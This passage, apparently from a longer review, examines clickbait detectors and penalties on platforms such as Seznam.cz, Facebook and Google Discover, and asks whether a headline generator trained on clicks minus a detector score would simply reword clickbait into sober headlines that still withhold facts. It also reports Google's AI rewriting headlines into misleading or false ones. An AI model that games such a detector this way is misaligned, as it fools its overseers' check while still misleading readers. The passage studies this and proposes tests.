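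Their remedy is to find cues that are reliable everywhere. The program sorts the training posts into 10 or 15 groups, called scenarios, according to the misleading patterns they seem to share. It gives each feature a weight and penalises reliance on features whose link with the clickbait label changes from one scenario to the next. From the remaining features, it discards as noise those that don't help within a particular scenario, and the classifier uses what is left.

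On the 2017 Webis corpus, this detector had an accuracy of 92.8 percent, compared with 88.7 percent for the best of six other detectors. It also scored highest on a set of Instagram posts and a set of fake and real news. The Webis scores aren't comparable with the official results on that corpus. If the detector's precision and recall are for the clickbait class, they match its accuracy only when about 55 percent of the test posts are clickbait, but 24 percent of the posts in the corpus are.

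The paper gives no separate score for disguised posts, so the gain may have come from elsewhere. Yu and colleagues checked 500 test posts from each dataset by hand and classed 23 to 27 percent as disguised. In two of the datasets, that is more than the share of posts labelled clickbait or fake, so the percentages may refer only to posts with those labels.

The detector would also lose much of its advantage if it were used to penalize headlines. It uses thumbnails and the creator's profile, including the account's age and follower count. With text alone, its accuracy on the Webis corpus fell by 5.2 points, to slightly below that of the best rival. A publisher's profile is the same whichever headline runs on an article, so the profile can't help a generator choose between A and C.

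The two examples in the paper's analysis are more revealing than the averages. One headline, labelled clickbait, invites readers to bid Rupert Murdoch farewell "by reliving his most controversial tweets". Five of the six rival detectors missed it. In the other, Anderson Cooper hits Trump with "a hard truth" about his place in history. Only the article states that truth, which is that Trump was the first president to be impeached twice. Yet the headline is labelled "not clickbait", so the paper marks four rivals wrong for flagging it.

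A method that removes unreliable cues can't correct a bias that is consistent across scenarios. If raters in every scenario are lenient toward text that withholds information in a sober tone, that tone reliably predicts a low clickbait rating, and the detector will keep using it.

Yu and colleagues also built a training set that doesn't depend on how posts look, by labelling widely shared WeChat posts as clickbait if readers left within ten seconds or nobody liked them. People who checked 500 posts from this set found that about 28 percent were disguised. A detector trained on these labels plus a tenth of the human labels eventually beat one trained on all the human labels. Such labels might catch headline C, because a reader who only wants to know the habit can find it and leave within seconds. They would miss a headline that withholds its main fact but leads to a long, enjoyable article.

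### Clickbait written by machines

During the generator's training, a penalty detector scores only machine-written headlines. Most detectors were trained on human-written headlines, and early researchers generated clickbait mainly to give detectors more training data.

*Deep Headline Generation for Clickbait Detection* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that condenses an article into a list of numbers and uses them to write a headline in either a clickbait or a plain style. Other parts of the system check whether the headline has the chosen style, matches the article and resembles real headlines. Simple classifiers trained on human-written headlines distinguished the two generated styles with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.98 for headlines modelled on news sites and 0.73 to 0.83 for those modelled on social media posts.

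The detectors separated the styles well even though the generated headlines had lost much of their content. The plain human headlines had an average topic similarity to their articles of 0.81, where 1 means identical, while the plain generated ones averaged about 0.4. For an article that gave the monthly price of Apple's music service and mentioned three free months, the system's plain headline was "the economic scorecard follow apple launch music testing", which contains neither fact and barely makes sense.

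Adding the generated clickbait to the training data improved detection by as much as 10 percent for one classifier, whose AUROC on social media posts rose from 0.62 to 0.68. *5 Sources of Clickbaits You Should Know!*, by Le, Shu and colleagues, tested the same approach with two other generators and with clickbait written by 85 crowdworkers and 125 students in journalism classes. The machine-written examples raised the AUROC of two leading 2017 challenge detectors from 0.71 to 0.77 for one and 0.76 for the other. The human-written examples made little difference, but each group supplied fewer than 800 of them, while each generator supplied more than 7,000.

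Some of these gains had little to do with the generated text. Clickbait was the minority class, so adding examples of it balanced the data. A standard statistical method that creates new data points between existing ones, without writing any text, raised one classifier's score from 0.65 to 0.75, as much as the best generator did. Le and colleagues did not ask readers how much the machine-written headlines seemed like clickbait, leaving that to later work.

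A detector trained on this kind of data might also learn to treat machine-written text as clickbait, because all the machine-written examples were clickbait and classifiers could distinguish them from human clickbait with up to 70 percent accuracy. In a penalty, this error would add roughly the same amount to every headline the generator writes and so cancel out. The detectors of Nofar and colleagues and Aperstein and colleagues could have the same problem, since people wrote all their neutral headlines and a GPT model wrote all their clickbait. A safer training set would include plain summaries by the same model that wrote the clickbait.

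These experiments leave open how well a detector trained on human clickbait catches clickbait from a modern language model. Hasan and colleagues' test provides some evidence. One detector caught 74 percent of the clickbait-style rewrites, and the other caught 98 percent.

### A parallel from toxic language

Automatic scores and human judgement have already disagreed in the related field of toxicity reduction. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tried to make language models produce less toxic text by removing toxic documents from the training data, discarding toxic outputs and steering the model with a classifier as it generated text. The automatic toxicity scores improved greatly. But after the strongest measures, human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained, and the models had become worse at handling text about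 marginalised groups and text in their dialects.

Some of that disagreement arises because a classifier's flags are less often right when toxic texts are rarer. Suppose a classifier flags 80 percent of toxic texts and 5 percent of harmless ones. If a fifth of a model's texts are toxic, 80 percent of the flags are right. If only one text in a hundred is toxic, about 14 percent are right, even though the classifier's error rates haven't changed. Similarly, once a generator rarely writes clickbait, most of what a clickbait penalty still punishes could be harmless, such as a numeral in a headline that needs one.

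The toxicity raters found texts that scored too high. Evasion causes the opposite error, because a generator that has moved from B to C produces texts that score too low. Raters who look only at flagged headlines would miss these texts, so any check for evasion has to include headlines that the detector passed.

Withholding is also harder to judge than toxicity. Readers can usually recognise an insult from the text alone, and they can often see that "the evening habit" is vague. But they can't detect some omissions without the article, such as the confession left out of the Spanish tweet about a Russian model. Human ratings were a sound check on the toxicity classifier because the raters had everything they needed. Ratings of headlines alone would have the same weakness as the clickbait labels.

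### What a decisive experiment would look like

Researchers would start with two copies of one reference model and use the same articles and measure of clicks for both. They would train one copy on clicks alone and the other on clicks minus the detector's score. They would repeat both runs several times, because results can differ by chance. People who had read the articles would then mark what each headline leaves out, without knowing which generator wrote it.

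Raters should agree on each article's main fact before they see any headline, and they should also mark exaggeration. Then a headline would not count as a success if it left out the main fact, like "New findings on blood sugar", or exaggerated it, like a claim that walking cures diabetes.

Tests should compare the two generators at equal click scores as well as after equal training. The comparison after equal training matters to a publisher who would otherwise train on clicks alone. In the invented example from the theory section, the penalty cut withholding from 92 to 73 percent on this comparison. Comparing at equal click scores shows whether the penalised generator gets its clicks more honestly. In the same example, its mean click score of 1.17 was about the same as the reference model's, but the reference model withheld the answer only 67 percent of the time.

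About 60 headlines from each generator would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 92 to 73 percent at the usual significance level. Distinguishing 73 from 67 percent would take roughly 900 from each for the same chance.

A second detector, never used in training, would help to explain the result:

| Score from the training detector | Score from the second detector | Withholding, according to readers | Likely explanation |
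|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Falls | The penalty works |
| Falls | Falls | Unchanged | Both detectors respond mainly to wording |
| Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged | The generator exploits a quirk of the training detector |

The second detector can't replace the readers. Molina, Sundar and colleagues (2021), in *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?*, ran four detectors on real headlines, and the detectors agreed only 47 percent of the time. Four detectors that each flagged a random quarter of headlines would agree 32 percent of the time. Molina and colleagues attribute such differences partly to differences in how researchers label the training headlines. In two further studies, headlines classed as clickbait didn't make people more curious than other headlines did. Researchers would therefore have to run the second detector on the reference model's headlines too, and look at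 the change in its score instead of the score itself.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment, but a simpler first test could use existing data. Researchers could have a model reword the 5,000 clickbait posts in the Webis spoiling corpus in a sober tone, ask people to confirm that each post still raises a question without answering it, and compare a detector's scores before and after. They could also reword headlines that leave nothing out, to separate the effect of withholding from the effect of machine-written style. This would measure how much a detector's score depends on wording when the withheld fact stays the same, but not how often a generator in training would exploit that dependence.

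## Clickbait penalties on live platforms

Social networks and news feeds penalise clickbait by ranking it lower, so that fewer people see it. The writers who might respond to this penalty are mostly people, who never see a clickbait score. They see only their traffic, which rises and falls for many reasons, whereas a generator in training gets a score for every headline it writes. Data from platforms can show how much a clickbait penalty reduces clicks and which signals identify disappointing headlines, but it is therefore only weak evidence of how a generator would reword its headlines.

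### Four penalties at Seznam.cz

Seznam.cz, a Czech internet company, runs a content feed with millions of daily users, hundreds of professional publishers and thousands of smaller creators. *Clickbait Mitigation in Industrial Recommender System* (Blahut, Koupil and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways of penalising clickbait in this feed. For each user and item, the feed's ranking model predicts the click-through rate and the time the user would spend on the item. The system then combines the two predictions into a ranking score. Several of the same researchers had worked on such combinations in *Combining Models for Better User Satisfaction in Video Recommendation* (Florian, Drdák and colleagues, 2020). All four penalties used the same fixed detector, a BERT-like model that reads only the title and rates it from 0 to 1.

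**Post-processing** leaves the ranking model alone and multiplies each item's ranking score by a factor that depends on its clickbait score c:

factor = 0.4 + 0.6 / (1 + (0.03/0.97)^(1 − 2(c − 0.1)/0.4))

The factor is 0.98 at a clickbait score of 0.1, 0.70 at 0.3 and 0.42 at 0.5, and it never drops below 0.4. With the invented scores from the theory section, summary A would keep 98 percent of its ranking score, sober headline C 58 percent and loud headline B 40 percent. C would outrank A only if C's original ranking score were at least 1.7 times A's. The curve is nearly flat above 0.5, so a publisher who lowered a title's clickbait score from 0.95 to 0.6 would gain almost nothing.

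A side network, called a shallow tower, receives only the clickbait score. During training, its output is added to the main model's predictions, so it can absorb the part of users' behaviour that clickbait explains. When the system ranks items for real users, it sets the clickbait score to zero. The ranking then reflects how users would respond if no title were clickbait.

**An extra loss term** changes what the ranking model learns. With p for the predicted click-through rate, the published formula is

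loss = log((1 − c)/c) × (2p − 1)

The sign appears to be wrong. For a title with a clickbait score of 0.95, the logarithm is about −2.9, so the loss falls as p rises and training would promote the title. Clickbait fell sharply in the live test, so the error is probably only in the write-up. With the opposite sign, training lowers predictions for titles scoring above 0.5 and raises them for those scoring below. Headline C would get a small push upwards, and A a push about three and a half times as strong.

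**Reinforcement learning** uses the same loss differently. The program samples articles from the catalogue, a second model (the critic) learns to predict the penalty, and the ranking model learns to avoid it. A KL term keeps the ranking model close to a frozen copy of itself, much as click training keeps a generator close to its reference model.

### What happened to clicks and reading

The researchers randomly assigned users to the versions. The table shows changes relative to the normal feed. An impression is one showing of an item, and the bounce rate is the share of clicks after which the user immediately leaves the article.

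| | Post-processing | Side network | Extra loss term | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions, not clickbait | +32.9% | +3.3% | +47.5% | +55.0% |
| Impressions, light clickbait | −20.1% | −3.4% | −35.9% | −37.3% |
| Impressions, heavy clickbait | −77.9% | −12.1% | −81.4% | −43.5% |
| Click-through rate | −4.2% | +0.9% | −22.0% | −27.6% |
| Clicks | −2.9% | −0.6% | −14.7% | −14.6% |
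| Time spent | −1.5% | +0.8% | +2.2% | −3.2% |
| Bounce rate | −3.3% | −0.3% | −13.1% | −6.1% |

Blahut and colleagues prefer post-processing. It removed almost twice as much heavy clickbait as reinforcement learning, with less than a sixth of the loss in click-through rate. It is also easy to adjust and works with any ranking model.

They don't test why it did so well, but a likely reason is that it leaves the click predictions intact. The system can still predict which of two ordinary titles a particular user would rather read. The extra loss term and reinforcement learning distort those predictions by design, raising them for any title with a low clickbait score whether or not the user cares about the subject. Both methods filled the feed with ordinary titles that people didn't click. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the table has only one setting for each method, and a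 weaker version of the extra loss term might have lost far fewer clicks.

With the extra loss term, users clicked 14.7 percent less but spent 2.2 percent more time reading, so the average click led to about 20 percent more reading. A publisher that sells subscriptions might well accept that trade. Adding the side network sacrificed almost nothing, but its effect was small, and it has no setting for making the penalty stronger.

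The clickbait categories come from the same detector that set the penalties, so a sober title that withholds its main fact may count as "not clickbait" in the table. Bounce rate and time spent don't depend on the detector, and they changed only slightly under post-processing. Clickbait was not too rare to matter, since light and heavy clickbait together must have filled over a quarter of the feed beforehand for ordinary titles to gain a third more impressions. Part of the explanation is that some clickbait titles lead to articles that people do read, as Blahut and colleagues observe.

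The study could not measure whether publishers changed their titles in response to the penalty. It randomised users, so every publisher's articles went to both the penalised and the normal feed, and there were no unpenalised publishers to compare against. Measuring adaptation would require an experiment that penalised only some publishers, for long enough that they noticed.

A ranking system also differs from a generator because it only chooses among finished titles. It can replace title B with somebody else's title C, but it cannot rewrite B. The nearest equivalent in headline generation is picking from a set of drafts, and the Seznam.cz results suggest scoring those drafts with an unadjusted click prediction and a separate penalty.

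### Facebook's demotions

Facebook first tried to identify clickbait by what people did after clicking. In *News Feed FYI* (2014), El-Arini and Tang explained that clickbait posts got many clicks, which moved them up the feed and showed them to more people. In a survey, however, 80 percent of the time people preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article. Facebook therefore added two signals to its ranking: whether people stayed away for a while after clicking a link or came straight back, and how many clicks the link got compared with likes, comments and shares. Facebook used the second signal because an article that many people open but few discuss has probably disappointed them.

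Both signals have weaknesses. Digiday pointed out that the first could punish publishers that deliver the news efficiently, because their readers also finish quickly. The second depends on clickbait earning clicks without earning reactions. *Click me…!*, a study of more than 4,400 Facebook posts from ten news sources, found that stock clickbait phrases and unusual punctuation were associated with more likes, shares and comments, while other clickbait features were associated with fewer. The second signal might therefore have missed some of the most obvious clickbait.

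Two years later, Peysakhovich and Hendrix wrote that the change had helped but that Pages, the accounts of publishers and other organisations, still relied on clickbait. Facebook then added a text classifier. Its staff sorted tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld necessary information or exaggerated, and the system learned which phrases were common in clickbait and rare elsewhere, much like an email spam filter. Facebook penalised whole Pages and web domains. According to Business Insider's *Facebook is changing its News Feed to try to stomp out 'clickbait'*, if a high percentage of a Page's posts were clickbait, Facebook would demote all its links, not only the clickbait. Facebook told the outlet that it was targeting the worst offenders and wanted to change publishers' incentives.

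A penalty on a Page's overall record lets a publisher avoid it by mixing clickbait with enough plain headlines, just as a generator can under a cap on its average score. Facebook partly fixed this in 2017, when Babu and colleagues announced that the system would also demote individual posts and would score withheld information and exaggeration separately. A Page that stopped posting clickbait would recover its normal reach. The training set had grown to hundreds of thousands of headlines, and by the end of 2018 Facebook had added ten more languages, including Romanian and Bengali.

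The 2017 system was meant to catch headlines that withhold information, but it still worked by finding characteristic phrases, so it would have found little to detect in headline C. Meta's undated guideline *Clickbait Links* covers posts that create misleading expectations, for instance by withholding information, but its examples are also phrases such as "You won't believe", along with capitals and too many exclamation marks.

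### Did publishers change their headlines?

None of the three Facebook announcements gives figures on how much clickbait publishers wrote before and after the penalties. Measuring clickbait in users' feeds can't show whether publishers wrote less of it, because a successful demotion makes clickbait rarer there even if publishers write as much as before. A convincing study would follow the same publishers over time and compare their Facebook posts with what they wrote for places without the penalty.

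An estimate of a penalty's effect would also have to allow for readers growing tired of clickbait. The Media Management and Transformation Centre (2021), a Swedish research centre, describes a study by its member Marcel Garz and a co-author, who trained an algorithm to find clickbait in more than two million tweets and Facebook posts by news outlets. On Facebook, they found a "wear-out" threshold at a clickbait share of 21 percent. Outlets below it could get more clicks, likes and shares by posting more clickbait, while outlets above it got less interaction than they could have had. A publisher well above the threshold would have a reason to cut back even without a penalty. However, if the data include the years after 2016, the threshold may partly reflect Facebook's demotion of Pages with a lot of clickbait, since demoted posts reach fewer people.

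Publishers can also move clickbait from the headline to the social media post that links to the article. *Diving Deep into Clickbaits* (2017) found that media organisations wrote clickbait messages on Facebook above links to articles whose headlines were not clickbait. Outlets that specialised in clickbait did this most. A penalty on headlines alone would give publishers a reason to do this, though the finding doesn't show that they were avoiding one. Similarly, a generator that writes both a headline and its accompanying post could put the curiosity gap in whichever text the detector doesn't score.

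There is better evidence that publishers adapt to rewards. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, reports that UK news sites write for Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles, by publishing daily pieces on personal finance and health under emotive headlines that border on clickbait. Plain factual headlines tend to do better in ordinary Google search. Press Gazette adds that the Discover tactics work, at least for a while. This is a journalist's observation, not a measurement, but it suggests that publishers write headlines to suit the system that ranks them. If so, they should also respond to a penalty, provided they can tell what triggers it.

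### Google Discover

Google (2026) released an update to Discover on 5 February 2026 meant to reduce clickbait and sensational content, starting with English-language users in the United States. The update also favoured local websites and those with expertise in a subject, so a publisher whose traffic fell could not know which change was responsible. One commenter quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *February 2026 Google Discover Core Update Rolling Out* (2026) reported losing almost all Discover traffic from 2 February, three days before the release.

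Google revised its advice to publishers on the same day, as its *Latest documentation updates* records. The advice now warns against misleading or exaggerated previews and against "withholding crucial information required to understand what the content is about". Search Engine Journal's *Google Revises Discover Guidelines Alongside Core Update* reports that the earlier version already asked for titles written "in a non-clickbait fashion", so the revision mostly makes an existing request more explicit.

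Headline B breaks this advice by exaggerating. Headline C probably follows it, because readers can tell that the article is about an evening habit and blood sugar. The rule that carries sanctions is even narrower, and Headline C would not break it. Google's *Discover content policies* prohibit previews that promise details the article doesn't contain, and Google may remove such content or, after repeated or serious violations, exclude the site.

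The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* reports on a test in which Google replaced publishers' headlines in Discover with shorter ones written by AI. The AI gave the headline "Steam Machine price revealed" to an Ars Technica article warning that Valve's Steam Machine would not be priced like a games console. A 9to5Google article advised readers not to expect faster charging from a new kind of wireless charger, and the AI gave it the false headline "Qi2 slows older Pixels". Google has since made the rewriting a permanent feature and told The Verge that it "performs well for user satisfaction".

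These examples show what a penalty would have to catch, though not whether training on clicks caused the errors. "Steam Machine price revealed" is short and calm and uses no stock phrase, so a detector that relies on tone could easily miss it. But it withholds the price and, like the Spanish tweet about compulsory vaccination, raises a question that the article doesn't answer.

### Tricks and quality

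Publishers choose how good to make the article as well as how to word the headline. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, analyse a game in which creators compete for recommendations by putting effort into quality and into tricks such as clickbait. In its simplest version,

engagement = quality + tricks

reader's benefit = quality − tricks/t + α

where t is the reader's tolerance for tricks and α is the benefit of content made with no effort. Tricks cost less than quality, and readers refuse content whose benefit to them is below zero. Creators therefore compete mainly through tricks and add just enough quality to stop readers from leaving. If t is 2 and α is 1, a creator who uses 4 units of tricks needs 1 unit of quality, and one who uses 6 needs 2. Quality and tricks rise together.

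Making tricks harder to use can therefore make content worse. Creators use fewer tricks, so they have less to make up for and invest less in quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for the simple version above when all readers have the same tolerance and the platform still ranks by engagement. If the platform instead ranks by quality alone, readers get better content, unless tricks take no effort.

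A clickbait penalty could resemble either case. If the detector recognised every trick, the penalty would cancel the reward for tricks, which is close to ranking by quality. If it recognised only familiar phrases, creators would have to work harder to find new tricks that still worked, which is closer to making tricks take more effort.

The model assumes that readers can judge the content before they open it, so it fits withholding poorly in that respect. Its empirical support is also weak. In survey data on the Twitter feeds of 1,730 people, angrier tweets tended to have more favourites, with a correlation of 0.13 in the feed ranked by engagement, but favourite counts are a doubtful measure of quality.

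### Penalties based on what readers do after the click

Bounces and reading time have an advantage over a clickbait score because changing a headline's tone doesn't directly affect them. Many people who click on headline C want only the name of the habit, and some will leave as soon as they find it. The table compares a penalty based on wording with one based on short visits.

| Headline and article | Wording-based detector | Penalty for short visits |
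|---|---|---|
| B, above a thin article | Heavy penalty | Heavy penalty |
| C, with the walk named in the first sentence | Little or none | Likely |
| C, with the walk named in the eighth paragraph | Little or none | Little or none, if readers keep looking |
| A, above a short, clear article | None | Possible, and undeserved |

The third row describes an obvious way to cheat, which is to keep readers on the page by burying the answer, as in the Lifehacker article on workout clothes. Immorlica and colleagues make a similar point about video creators, who can raise watch time by keeping people watching after they have stopped enjoying the video. A penalty for short visits could push publishers to withhold the answer twice, first in the headline and then in the article. A generator could do this only if it wrote the whole page, not just the headline.

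Experience on both platforms suggests combining the two kinds of signal. Seznam.cz already used predicted reading time in its ranking, but clickbait still filled a large part of its feed. Adding the detector's score lowered the bounce rate in all four tests, so the score contained information about disappointing articles that the reading-time predictions lacked. Facebook also found that its behavioural signals were not enough and added a text classifier.

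After-click signals are also hard to use for training a generator because they need a lot of traffic. Only people who click can bounce, and an average Upworthy headline gets 54 clicks. At a bounce rate of 40 percent, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points in either direction. New headlines have no clicks, so the generator would have to learn from a model that predicts bounces, and it could exploit that model's errors as it exploits those of a click predictor.

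After-click signals also leave out readers who saw the headline but didn't click, the ones who lost out in Serra-Garcia's experiment. A spoiler penalty accounts for them because it depends on what the headline tells the reader.
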